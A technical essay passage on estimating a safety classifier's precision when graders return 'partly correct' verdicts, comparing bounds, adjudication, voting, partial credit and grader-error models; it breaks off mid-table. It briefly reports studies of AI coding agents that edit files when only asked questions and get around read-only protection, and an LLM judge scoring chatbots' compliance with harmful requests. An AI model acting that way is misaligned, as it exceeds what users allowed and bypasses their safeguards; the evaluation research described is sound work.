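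The students' own improvement is weak evidence, because they wrote the new rules and had already seen the texts. Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with 165 crowd workers (people paid online to label texts), each randomly assigned to one codebook. For this codebook, ten workers got the old version and 12 got the new one, and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Disagreement among the workers, measured by Gini impurity, fell from 0.42 to 0.29, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Gini impurity would also fall if a rule led everyone to answer "no", but alpha, which corrects for lopsided answers, rose from 0.05 to 0.36.

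The workers' agreement with the students rose only from 60 to 66 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.167). So the new rules made the workers more consistent with each other, but the experiment doesn't show that they applied the rules as the authors meant them. With 22 workers and 20 texts, the experiment could also have missed a real improvement.

Precision depends on whether verdicts match the rule's intended meaning, and agreement among graders is only indirect evidence of that. People who count how often a keyword appears will get the same answer, but the count may have little to do with the concept being measured. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing unclear texts into a category, for example by coding them all as 0, can increase agreement while making the labels less valid.

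Still, the case for better rubrics is strong. Across the 14 studies, alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to just below zero for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The codebook for emotive rhetoric didn't say whether routine thanks and praise count as emotive, and one more sentence could settle that. The crowd workers' education, political knowledge and news habits didn't reliably predict how well they agreed with the students, which suggests that clearer rules would have helped more than different graders.

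#### Regrading all 200 flags

A new rule can affect flags that already have firm verdicts. Suppose 34 of the 200 flags are for replies that quote a slur to teach about it. Graders called 10 of these correct, 18 partly correct and 6 incorrect under the vague rule. The other 12 partly correct flags are for replies about a dose shown in a photo that is now missing, so rewriting the rule won't settle them.

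| New rule | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Range for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original verdicts) | 150 | 30 | 20 | 75 to 90 percent |
| Quoting a slur to teach is acceptable | 140 | 12 | 48 | 70 to 76 percent |
| Quoting a slur to teach is offensive | 174 | 12 | 14 | 87 to 93 percent |

Either rule narrows the range from 15 points to six. But both new ranges extend beyond the old one, because the old bounds assumed the firm verdicts were right and each new rule overturns some of them. If the team regraded only the 30 partly correct flags, it would miss these overturned verdicts. Under the first new rule, it would report 75 to 81 percent while still counting as correct ten flags that are wrong under that rule.

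For the same classifier and the same flags, one rule gives a precision of 70 to 76 percent and the other gives 87 to 93 percent. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. A team that writes its rule after looking at the flags can see which version will make the classifier look better. It could avoid choosing a rule for that reason by having people who haven't seen the verdicts write it, and then grading a fresh sample. The fresh sample would also prevent graders from remembering their earlier answers.

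### Asking another grader

An adjudicator can settle a partly correct case if they have information or knowledge of the rubric that the first grader lacked. For example, an adjudicator who can open the missing photo and see the dose can grade the flag for harmful medical advice as correct or incorrect. One who knows the rubric better can correct the first grader's misreading of it.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used LLM judges to test whether AI coding agents do more than the user asked. One judge looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked questions. A person labelled ten of its cases without seeing its verdicts and disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments, Markdown text or a context document, and the person had misread the rubric, assuming that such edits didn't count.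 The rubric covered any "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering", so Lim and Neo concluded that the judge was right. Their table gives the judge's precision as 0.55, based on the person's original answers. If those three verdicts count as right, it becomes 1.00.

The wording of the rule supports that conclusion, and Lim and Neo report the disagreement openly. But they reviewed only the disputed cases. Reviewing only the flags a grader rejected can raise precision but cannot lower it, because nobody rechecks the flags the grader accepted.

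When the rule is vague and the adjudicator has no further evidence, the new verdict is just one more reading, even if the adjudicator is an expert. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, specialists agreed only 60 percent of the time on the hardest texts. If adjudicators of the 30 flags agreed at that rate, a second adjudicator would disagree with the first on about 12 of them.

Some teams use a vote. For *AEGIS2.0*, Nvidia's dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had at least three people label each item and used the majority's answer of safe or unsafe. Their annotators agreed about 74 percent of the time. Someone who sees only a final label of "unsafe" can't tell whether the vote was unanimous or divided.

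Voting makes verdicts more repeatable, but under a vague rule they converge on the most popular reading. Suppose that for each of the 30 partly correct flags, 60 percent of all possible graders would call it right. A single adjudicator would then uphold about 18 of them, for a precision of 84 percent. A majority of three graders would uphold a given flag about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time. The largest panel would therefore uphold nearly all 30, raising precision to close to 90 percent with no change in graders' opinions. That figure is right if the team has defined the truth as whatever most of its users would answer and the panel resembles those users. Without such a definition, the team has no reason to prefer 90 percent to 84.

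An adjudicator can leave some cases unsettled. In the recheck of the UN speech segments, "ambiguous" remained an allowed answer. Adjudicating this way settles the cases that only needed a second look and leaves an interval to account for the rest.

### Fixing the line by policy

A company can also decide in advance how to treat every ambiguous case. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the Nvidia dataset, designed to allow this. Annotators could label an ambiguous conversation "Needs Caution", and users of the data could then treat that label as unsafe (the defensive policy) or safe (the permissive one). Annotators labelled 639 of the 1,199 test conversations unsafe, 412 safe and 148 "Needs Caution", so 66 percent of the test set is unsafe under the defensive policy and 53 percent under the permissive one.

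Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on the same data under the two policies.

| Test data | F1 with "Needs Caution" trained as unsafe | F1 with "Needs Caution" trained as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test set | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The two versions differed by nine points on each of the first two datasets, in opposite directions, but they ranked texts from least to most harmful almost equally well. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, was 0.941 for both on Nvidia's test set, and 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's. The policy mostly changed the classifier's cutoff between safe and unsafe.

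People assign the "Needs Caution" label, so it carries over to an audit fairly directly. Suppose all 30 partly correct flags are on texts that people would label "Needs Caution". Precision is 90 percent under the defensive policy, which counts those texts as unsafe, and 75 percent under the permissive policy, which counts them as safe and the flags as false alarms. The names can be confusing because the defensive policy is more cautious about safety but gives the lenient count of precision.

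A policy can settle what counts as harmful, but it can't supply a missing fact. A company might sensibly block every reply that approves a dose shown in a photo the company can't see, but blocking the reply doesn't make the dose dangerous. If the label is "harmful medical advice", the company still doesn't know whether the flag is right. If it renames the label "medical advice we can't verify", the flag is right, but the precision figure is now for a different label.

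#### When the classifier gives the middle answer

The "controversial" label in Qwen3Guard comes from the classifier, not from a grader. Qwen trained some models to lean towards calling a text unsafe and others to lean towards calling it safe, and labelled a text "controversial" when their predictions conflicted. The label marks texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Qwen's strict mode counts these texts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. Changing the mode changes which texts the classifier flags, so it changes both the numerator and the denominator of precision. In the running example, the 200 flags are already fixed, and only the graders' verdicts on them are in question.

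Loose mode scored much higher than strict mode on ToxicChat and much lower on Aegis. Qwen reports that the largest version of Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 90.0 across seven English benchmarks of user prompts, using whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. Using only strict mode would give an average of 86.2, and using only loose mode would give 86.3. PolyGuard, the best competing classifier in the comparison, has only one mode and averages 87.0. Qwen3Guard therefore leads PolyGuard by three points when Qwen picks the better mode for each benchmark, but trails it by less than one point when the mode is fixed.

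Qwen marks the 90.0 with an asterisk and explains how it chose the scores. The method is also defensible, because a customer who knows its own policy would pick the mode that fits, and a classifier that can adapt to different policies is more useful than one that can't. But the customer has to choose a mode before seeing the score, whereas the average uses whichever mode scored better. The choice matters much less for English replies. The largest version averages 83.6 in strict mode, 82.4 in loose mode and 83.9 with the better mode each time, and the best competitor averages 79.9, so Qwen3Guard leads in either mode.

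#### Choosing where people agree

One might choose the line by checking where people agree most. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *MUSE* for an LLM judge that sorts chatbots' replies to harmful requests into five levels, including full and partial compliance. They compared a strict boundary, which counts only full compliance as a success for the attacker, with a soft boundary, which also counts partial compliance. The table gives Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

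| Boundary | Judge and human (140 replies) | Two humans (50 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Soft | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Wang and colleagues use the soft boundary as their main comparison, partly because people agree more with each other there. That seems reasonable, but with only 50 replies, the difference between 0.56 and 0.69 could be due to chance. The judge also agreed with people slightly less at the soft boundary than at the strict one.

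The choice also affects precision. At the strict boundary, people confirmed 29 of the 50 replies (58 percent) that the judge labelled full compliance. The published agreement figures imply that at the soft boundary they confirmed 74 of 100. The judge looks considerably better at the soft boundary, but neither percentage would necessarily hold in ordinary use, because the sample deliberately included many compliant replies.

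Other projects take the strictest approach. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models find patterns in tables of data. It graded each answer correct, partial or incorrect, and counted only the correct ones. With only a Python tool, the models got 543 of 840 answers fully right, or 64.6 percent. Counting only correct answers suits these questions because a partial answer may be useless, for example when an analyst has to name two variables that interact and names only one.

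The strict count still affects how we read improvements, because an answer that goes from partly correct to correct adds as much to accuracy as one that goes from completely wrong to correct. When Jia and colleagues also gave the models precomputed statistics about each table, accuracy rose to 76.7 percent. Counting the partly correct answers in each condition would show how much of that gain came from answers that were already partly correct.

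### Dropping the unclear cases

A team that drops the 30 partly correct flags and reports a precision of 88.2 percent is assuming that about 26 or 27 of them are right. The team would probably want to check that assumption if it wrote it down, but it can divide by 170 without ever stating it.

Lim and Neo dropped cases this way when they checked another of their judges, which looked for coding agents that got around a file's read-only protection. The person checking ten sampled runs answered "can't tell" for two of them because the transcript didn't contain enough evidence. The person agreed with the judge on the other eight. Lim and Neo left out the two unclear runs, so the table lists a precision of 1.00.

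If the judge had flagged neither of the unclear runs, precision would still be 1.00. If it had flagged both, counting them as wrong would reduce the share of flags confirmed to between 50 and 71 percent before any weighting, because the sample contained only four to seven flags. Lim and Neo publish the number of excluded cases and describe the check as a way to catch serious faults in the judges rather than to measure their accuracy closely. Leaving out two runs does little harm for that purpose, but a reader who remembers only the 1.00 would have too much confidence in the judge.

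#### Unreadable heart scans

Medical researchers have more experience with this problem. CT scans of the heart can show whether an artery is dangerously narrowed, but some are too unclear to read, for example because of calcium in the artery wall. Researchers check the scans against invasive angiography, in which doctors thread a thin tube to the heart and inject dye. The unclear result comes from the test being checked, like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, while angiography usually gives a clear answer.

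In a 2012 BMJ study, Schuetz and others asked what happens when researchers leave out the unreadable scans. They found 26 studies, covering 2,298 patients, that reported enough detail to compare methods. Sensitivity (medicine's name for recall) was 98.2 percent when they left out the unreadable scans and 92.7 percent when they counted them as errors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study, treating all the unreadable parts of scans as positive, or all as negative, can also make the test look too accurate.

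Counting unclear results as errors is called "intention to diagnose". *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to avoiding bias, recommends and explains this method. An unclear scan counts as a missed case if the patient turns out to have the disease and as a false alarm if the patient turns out to be healthy. No doctor could follow this rule, because it treats an unclear scan as positive exactly when the patient is healthy. It is a worst case, like the strict count. A later meta-analysis, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, used the same worst case to estimate predictive values, including positive predictive value (precision).

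*Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) is the closest parallel to a precision audit. It covered 285 vessels in candidates for heart valve replacement, and 78 of the vessels were unreadable. The positive predictive value was 56 percent without the unreadable vessels and 27 percent with them. These percentages are consistent with counting every unreadable vessel as positive when only about nine of the 78 (12 percent) had significant disease.

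If the researchers hadn't known the true state of the unreadable vessels, the bounds on the positive predictive value would have been roughly 20 and 85 percent. That interval would have been too wide to guide treatment, but it would have included the true value of 27 percent. Dropping the unreadable vessels gave 56 percent, about twice the true value for the full set.

Dropping cases doesn't always distort the result much. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the 26 studies that Schuetz and others used, with a statistical model that allowed for the missing results. Its estimates of sensitivity and specificity were close to those from leaving the unreadable scans out. But any such model needs an assumption about how the missing results relate to the rest, and a model that assumes they are similar will tend to give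 about the same estimates as dropping them.

The medical studies could check their assumptions because angiography showed which patients were ill. An audit team usually has no such test for a joke that some readers find cruel. The team therefore can't use the heart scans to work out how far off 88.2 percent is, but the scans show that unclear cases can be right much less often than clear ones.

### Where each practice lands in the interval

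Defenders of the bounds can accept most of the case for settling unclear flags, but they object to reporting the result without stating the choice that produced it. Every practice that doesn't change the firm verdicts amounts to choosing a value for *r*, the share of the 30 partly correct flags that are right.

| Treatment of the 30 partly correct flags | Implied *r* | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|
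| Policy treats ambiguous replies as acceptable | 0 | 75.0 percent |
| One adjudicator upholds 18 | 0.60 | 84.0 percent |
| The team drops them | 0.88 | 88.2 percent |
| Policy treats ambiguous replies as harmful | 1 | 90.0 percent |

Readers can work out every row of this table from the counts of 150, 30 and 20, but if they have only "88 percent precision", they can't recover the counts or tell whether the team dropped 30 flags or none. Publishing the counts takes one extra line, and the team can still report the figure it prefers.

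The need for a classifier to act on every reply also doesn't fully justify making graders answer yes or no. The software can send doubtful replies to a human reviewer instead of blocking or allowing them. Even when it must block or allow a reply, the company may still want to know how many of the blocked replies were really harmful, and it can't learn that from forced yes-or-no answers.

The two approaches also work well together. Nakamura and colleagues recommend improving the codebook until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements, then using their ambiguity-aware bounds for the disagreements that remain. For the 200 flags, the team would choose a rule about quoted slurs before seeing its effect on precision, regrade everything, and look for the missing photos. If the rule treats the quotations as offensive and the photos never turn up, the team would report a precision of 87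 to 93 percent under the new rule and explain that the six-point range comes from 12 replies about doses nobody could check.

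## Counting partly correct verdicts as degrees of correctness

Resolving each "partly correct" verdict as correct or incorrect makes sense only if every flag is really one or the other, and some flags are in fact partly correct. Suppose a classifier flags a reply for "severe self-harm content" and the reply contains one mild, passing mention of self-harm. A grader who has read the whole reply and knows the rubric would still answer "partly correct", because the classifier found the right kind of harm but overstated its severity. More information would not change that verdict.

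A grader who has to answer yes or no must count this flag the same as either a self-harm flag on a cake recipe or one on a reply that urges self-harm, and either answer leaves out something true. Bounds have a similar problem. If each of the 30 partly correct flags is about half right, neither bound describes the team's classifier, because 75 percent counts all 30 as worthless and 90 percent counts them all as perfect. Reporting an interval also suggests that the team is missing information, when the graders know exactly what is wrong with each flag.

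### Partial credit

The alternative is to give each partly correct flag a weight *w* between 0 and 1, so that

$$\text{precision}_w = \frac{c + wp}{n}$$

With half credit, the 200 flags score (150 + 15)/200, or 82.5 percent. If the weight differs from flag to flag, the *wp* in the formula becomes the sum of the weights, so only their average matters. For example, weighting all 30 partly correct flags at 0.5 gives the same score as weighting 15 at 0.2 and 15 at 0.8. Manski's bound covers any such weights, so a team that rejects the yes-or-no assumption can still publish 75 to 90 percent as the range over all partial-credit schemes.

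Harju and Mesaros (2023), in *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall*, reach a more general formula from fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong to a set to some degree. They work on software that recognizes sounds in recordings. Let *gᵢ* be the reference label for item *i* and *hᵢ* the classifier's output, both between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{graded precision} = \frac{\sum_i \min(g_i, h_i)}{\sum_i h_i}$$

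The minimum is the amount that the output and the label have in common. When the classifier outputs only yes or no, every flag has *hᵢ* = 1, and the formula reduces to the average label among the flags, (*c* + *wp*)/*n*.

The general version also gives a classifier higher precision if it assigns lower scores to flags that are only partly correct. Suppose it gave the 30 partly correct flags a score of 0.5 and the other 170 a score of 1. With half credit, the numerator is still 165, but the denominator falls from 200 to 185, so precision rises to 89.2 percent.

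Harju and Mesaros show how much information a yes-or-no cutoff can discard. The organizers of a 2023 sound-recognition challenge collected graded labels, then converted them to yes-or-no labels for the evaluation with a cutoff of 0.5. Six of the 17 types of sound dropped out of the evaluation because too few segments had labels above the cutoff. In a small constructed example, the outputs and labels are all close to 0.5 but on opposite sides of it. Precision is 88.9 percent with graded labels and zero after the cutoff. Harju and Mesaros think such errors are unlikely to mislead much in practice, since they tend to average out over many segments unless most labels are near the cutoff.

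Graded scores also tend to be higher. The challenge's baseline system had an average F1 across sound types of 35.0 with yes-or-no labels and 65.5 with graded ones. A random system's score rose from 9.1 to 23.0. So a team that has promised 80 percent precision, meaning that 80 percent of flags are right, can't use a half-credit score of 82.5 to show that it kept the promise.

### What the average measures

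A half-credit score measures how correct flags are on average, rather than the chance that a flag is correct, as these three classifiers show.

| Classifier | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Half-credit score | Strict to lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 30 | 20 | 82.5 percent | 75 to 90 percent |
| B | 165 | 0 | 35 | 82.5 percent | 82.5 percent |
| C | 130 | 70 | 0 | 82.5 percent | 65 to 100 percent |

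Classifier C never flags a wholly innocent reply, while 35 of B's 200 flags are plainly wrong. A company that mostly fears blocking innocent replies would choose C, and one that needs a flag to be exactly right would choose B. The half-credit score can't help either company choose, because B and C tie. The choice of weight determines the ranking, since C ranks first and B last at any weight above 0.5, and the order reverses at any weight below 0.5.

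The formula for partial credit is the same as the earlier one for precision, with *w* in place of *r*, the share of partly correct flags that are right. But *w* is a choice about how to value the flags, not a fact about them like *r*. A severity label can be half right, but a dose in a missing photo was either dangerous or not, so half credit for a reply about it amounts to a guess that half of such doses were dangerous.

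Graded labels often come from votes, which causes the same confusion. In the sound data, each label was an average of many workers' yes-or-no answers, weighted towards workers who seemed more competent. A label of 0.5 means that about half of the weighted answers were yes, but the sound may have been perfectly clear to anyone with good headphones. Likewise, if 60 percent of graders call a joke cruel, the team learns something about its graders, not that the joke is 60 percent harassment.

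### Letting graders tick more than one answer

Response-set grading records doubt without assigning it a weight. The grader ticks every verdict a reasonable person could give, so a flag can be marked "right", "wrong" or both.

Suppose the team regrades the 30 partly correct flags this way, and graders tick only "right" for 8, only "wrong" for 7 and both for 15. If the other verdicts stay the same, the strict count becomes 158 of 200 (79 percent) and the lenient count 173 of 200 (86.5 percent). The interval is half as wide as before and easier to interpret, because it now covers only flags that a reasonable person could judge either way. But the other verdicts might change too, so the team should regrade all 200 flags. If graders also ticked "wrong" for ten of the 150 flags they first called correct, the strict count would fall to 148 (74 percent).

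Ticking both boxes still doesn't show why both answers are reasonable. In their earlier paper on task indeterminacy, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish missing context from a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype", but graders would tick both boxes in either case.

#### How forced choices hide doubt

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters may pick only one answer. In their model, a rater has a set of answers that seem reasonable, may make a mistake in reporting it, and then picks one answer from the set if the form allows only one. Leaving mistakes aside, the share of raters who pick yes is

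$$P(\text{picks yes}) = P(\text{only yes is reasonable}) + f \cdot P(\text{both are reasonable})$$

where *f* is how often a rater who finds both answers reasonable picks yes. The form records only the left-hand side, so many combinations on the right fit it equally well.

Suppose 40 of 100 graders say that a flag is right and 60 say it is wrong. They may all be sure of their answers. Or 10 may accept only "right", 30 only "wrong", and the other 60 both, splitting evenly when they have to choose. "Right" is a reasonable answer to 40 graders in the first case and to 70 in the second. We couldn't tell the two cases apart by adding graders, so this is another identification problem, caused by the rating form.

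The problem gets worse when a team uses such ratings to check an LLM judge, because people and language models may choose differently when both answers seem reasonable. Suppose the second case is true, and an LLM judge has the same mix of views as the graders but picks "right" only a tenth of the time in those situations. It will pick "right" 16 percent of the time overall, against the graders' 40 percent, and will look like a poor judge although it shares their view of the flag. A judge with quite different views could match the 40 percent by chance.

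Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 real rating tasks. They chose judges by the standard method, which uses forced choices, and by their own, which uses response sets. The judges chosen by the standard method performed as much as 31 percent worse, though this maximum doesn't show the typical difference.

The first version of the paper, which gave the figure of 34 percent, looked closely at toxic comments. The researchers had people's forced choices but not their response sets, so they tried different values of a parameter, β, for how often someone who answers "not toxic" also thinks "toxic" would be reasonable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at every value of β on the usual check, which counts how often a judge matches the human label. Sonnet's filtering decisions also matched people's best if the forced choices hid nothing (β = 0). But from β =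 0.3 upwards, Mistral Small's decisions matched better, and at 0.3 Sonnet's were 34.5 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

An error in the other direction would be even worse. If β is really zero, Mistral Small is 90 percent worse than Sonnet. So a team that has only forced-choice ratings has to guess β, which determines which judge is better. The researchers argued that 0.3 was plausible because ratings from the two models that agreed best with people implied values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three models they listed gave 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11, and language models' ratings are indirect evidence of how people rate.

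The value of β also affects estimates of how much content is toxic. Raising β from 0 to 0.05, a small amount of hidden doubt, doubled the share of outputs that counted as toxic when the cutoff was half of the raters. This suggests that many comments lay just under the cutoff.

### A separate answer for "can't tell"

A form can also give missing evidence its own box. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure of ambiguity for labelling tasks that offer "can't solve" as an answer. They define ambiguity as the chance that one annotator finds the task unsolvable or, failing that, disagrees with a second annotator who also finds it solvable. If *q*₀ is the share of annotators who answer "can't solve" and *qₖ* is the share who choose label *k*, then

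$$\text{ambiguity} = 1 - \frac{1}{1-q_0}\sum_k q_k^2$$

and ambiguity is 1 if everyone answers "can't solve". When nobody does, the formula gives the ordinary Gini impurity. Here are some values for a flag that ten graders have checked.

| Right | Wrong | Can't tell | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |

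The two rows with 0.50 need different remedies. Graders who split evenly probably need a clearer rule. If half can't tell and the rest agree, somebody should look for the photo. Klugmann and Kondermann also offer a modified measure that scores the even split as 1 and leaves the other row at 0.5, but this gives an even split the same score as a flag that nobody can judge. A team is better off keeping the counts in all three boxes and using the ambiguity score to decide which flags to look at first.

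The ambiguity score also can't serve as a weight for partial credit, because it is 0.32 whether eight graders call a flag right and two call it wrong, or the reverse.

With only a few graders, the ambiguity score is uncertain. Klugmann and Kondermann handle this with Bayesian statistics, updating a prior distribution over the possible shares of answers with the observed answers to find which ambiguity values remain plausible. Suppose the prior is flat, meaning that every combination of shares is equally likely. If three graders all say "right", the formula applied directly gives an ambiguity of 0, but the average after updating is about 0.39. With 30 unanimous graders, that average falls to about 0.09. Most audits have one to three graders per flag, which is too few to establish that any particular flag is clear-cut.

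### Learning from an ambiguous instruction

The same doubt affects classifiers that learn from a language model's labels. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard mathematical theory of learning from examples, to tasks described in ordinary language. One example is an instruction to label comments toxic or safe that doesn't mention sarcasm. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. The language model may follow either reading, and its labels don't show which one the company meant.

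Suppose the two readings disagree on a share *D* of comments. On each of those comments, a classifier's answer can match only one reading, so its error rates under the two readings must add up to at least *D*, and at least one of them must be *D*/2 or more. Extra labels can't help the classifier find the right reading, because the labels would look the same whichever one the company meant. If the readings disagree on 10 percent of comments, every classifier has an error rate of at least 5 percent under one of them. A classifier that tosses a coin on each disputed comment and gets the rest right has an error rate of 5 percent under both. With three possible labels for a comment, the unavoidable error on that comment is two thirds, and with *k* labels it is 1 − 1/*k*.

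Anahtarci describes the set of allowed labelings as a version of Manski's identified set, and the argument also applies to partial credit. True precision for the 200 flags could be anywhere from 75 to 90 percent. Half credit gives 82.5 percent, which can be wrong by at most 7.5 points, while any other single figure could be wrong by more. This argument for half credit requires no view about how bad the flags are, but it appeals only to someone who wants to limit the largest possible error.

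The practical evidence for NL-PAC is thin so far. To measure *D*, Anahtarci counts a label as allowed if a particular language model gives it at least a chosen probability, so the result depends on the model, the prompt and the cutoff. In a test with Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, one prompt gave an unavoidable error above zero, but a paraphrase of the same instruction gave none. A result of zero doesn't prove that an instruction is clear, because the model may miss a reading that people would accept. The calculation also lets the reading change from comment to comment. When Anahtarci tried two readings, each applied to every comment, they failed the conditions for carrying the result over. The *D*/2 floor is sound for any two readings that the labels can't distinguish, but how large *D* is for human readers is still unknown.

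### Choosing a weight for a yes-or-no action

Partial credit doesn't reflect the consequences of a flag, which are all or nothing. An alert either wakes an engineer or doesn't, and a partly correct flag still blocks the whole reply.

A weight can still be useful as a measure of cost. Say that blocking an innocent reply costs 1, blocking a harmful one costs 0, and blocking a reply with a partly correct flag costs *k*. The average cost per flag is then

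$$\frac{(n - c - p) + kp}{n} = 1 - \frac{c + (1-k)p}{n}$$

so a partial-credit score with *w* = 1 − *k* is one minus the average cost. Half credit means that blocking a mild mention does half as much damage as blocking a cake recipe. A team can defend or attack that claim, which is more than it can do with a 0.5 that someone picked because it lies in the middle.

Put this way, the weight need not lie between 0 and 1. Blocking a mild mention of self-harm might cut off a person who was asking for help, and a team could reasonably consider that worse than blocking a recipe. If *k* is 1.2, the weight is −0.2 and the score is 72 percent, below the strict count. The harm also depends on the action, since showing the same person a helpline number might do none. It is therefore hard to justify one fixed weight for every flag and action.

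### Severity scales

When harm comes in degrees, a severity scale keeps the information that a yes-or-no question loses and still gives a definite answer for each action. In Apollo Research (2026), for instance, language models that monitor AI agents score failures from 1 to 10 instead of sorting actions into safe and dangerous.

Auditors can do the same with the graders' verdicts. Suppose all 200 flags are for self-harm content, and graders rate 90 of the replies severe, 60 moderate, 30 mild and 20 harmless. The company then decides how severe a reply must be to justify each action.

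| Action, if taken on every flag | Lowest severity that justifies it | Replies that qualify | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | Mild | 180 | 90 percent |
| Send to a human reviewer | Moderate | 150 | 75 percent |
| Block | Severe | 90 | 45 percent |

The lenient figure of 90 percent and the strict figure of 75 percent are now each the precision for a different action. Giving the mild replies half credit would average the two figures to 82.5 percent, which is the precision for neither action. The table also shows that blocking on every flag would be a mistake more than half the time, which a reader could not tell from "75 to 90 percent" alone.

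This works only if the rubric describes each level well enough for graders to tell them apart, and if the company sets its thresholds before it sees the results. Graders will still be unsure about some replies. If they can't decide whether ten of the 90 are severe or moderate, precision for blocking lies between 40 and 45 percent and the other two figures don't change. But if twelve flagged replies are missing crucial evidence, they could be anything from harmless to severe, so all three figures need a six-point range.

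## Estimating one number with a model of grader error

The bounds of 75 and 90 percent treat all 30 partly correct flags alike, although a team often has some evidence about them. If three people grade every flag and one answers "partly correct", the flag is probably right when the other two answer "correct" and probably wrong when they answer "incorrect". The strict and lenient counts ignore this evidence, along with any record of how accurate a grader or an LLM judge has been. The argument for a statistical model of grader error is that it can use this information to estimate a single figure instead of a 15-point interval.

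### Estimating error rates from agreement

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating graders' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. In its simplest form, each grader *j* has a sensitivity *aⱼ*, the chance of confirming a flag that is right, and a specificity *bⱼ*, the chance of rejecting a flag that is wrong. Write *θ* for precision. The chance that three graders all confirm a flag is then

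$$P(\text{all confirm}) = \theta\,a_1a_2a_3 + (1-\theta)(1-b_1)(1-b_2)(1-b_3)$$

Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the graders err independently given the truth. When a flag is wrong, for example, the chance that one grader misses the error must not depend on whether another grader missed it. Three graders can answer yes or no in eight combinations, and the eight frequencies add up to one, so the team has seven separate values to work with. The model also has seven unknowns, which are precision and two rates for each grader, so the team can solve for precision if each grader does better than chance.

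In practice, a program starts from a guess about each flag, such as the majority vote. It works out how often each grader departs from that guess, gives more weight to graders who seem accurate, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Suppose three equally good graders check 10,000 flags. All three confirm 5,834, exactly two confirm 1,998, only one confirms 702, and none confirms 1,466. If the graders' errors are independent, these counts fit a precision of 80 percent, with each grader correctly judging 90 percent of right flags and 90 percent of wrong flags.

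The method can accept three-way verdicts, but the team must first decide which true categories a flag can belong to. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival way of combining LLM judges, describes a version with one class per rating category, so each flag is truly correct, truly partly correct or truly incorrect. If the program estimated that 12 percent of flags were truly partly correct, the team would still have to decide how to count them. *AGORA* notes that if quality varies continuously, as severity does, a model with a few fixed classes is misspecified.

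Alternatively, the team can assume that every flag is either right or wrong and treat "partly correct" as one of three answers a grader might give. The model then uses the other graders' verdicts to estimate how many of the partly correct flags are right. This produces a single precision figure, but the assumption may not hold for the ambiguous joke.

### Correcting for known error rates

A team that already knows how often its judge errs doesn't need several graders. Suppose an LLM judge confirms a share *w* = 0.80 of a classifier's flags, with sensitivity *a* = 0.95 and specificity *b* = 0.90. The confirmed flags are a mixture of right flags that the judge accepted and wrong flags that it failed to reject:

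$$w = \theta a + (1-\theta)(1-b)$$

Solving for precision gives

$$\theta = \frac{w+b-1}{a+b-1} = \frac{0.70}{0.85} \approx 0.82$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. With these error rates, the judge's raw figure is too high when true precision is below 67 percent and too low when it is above.

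The correction assumes that the error rates are accurate for the flags being graded. Lee and colleagues widen the confidence interval because those rates are estimated from a sample. If the team measures the judge on 100 right flags and 100 wrong ones, then runs it on 200 new flags, the formula gives an interval of about eight points either way. Running the judge on unlimited new flags would only narrow that to about five points.

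Error rates measured on a different population are harder to allow for. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction magnifies such a mismatch in proportion to 1/(*a* + *b* − 1). That factor is 1.2 for the judge above, which is small enough to be harmless, but 3.3 for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6. Lee and colleagues stress that their estimate stays unbiased when the share of right answers differs between the human-labelled data and the new data, which is true as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

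Partly correct verdicts cause a problem earlier, when the team measures the judge. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders don't disagree, or that an agreed procedure has already resolved any disagreements. Suppose instead that the team measures its judge on the 200 flags with 150 correct, 30 partly correct and 20 incorrect verdicts. The judge confirms 143 of the correct flags, 15 of the partly correct ones and 2 of the incorrect ones, or 80 percent overall.

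| The 30 partly correct flags | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|
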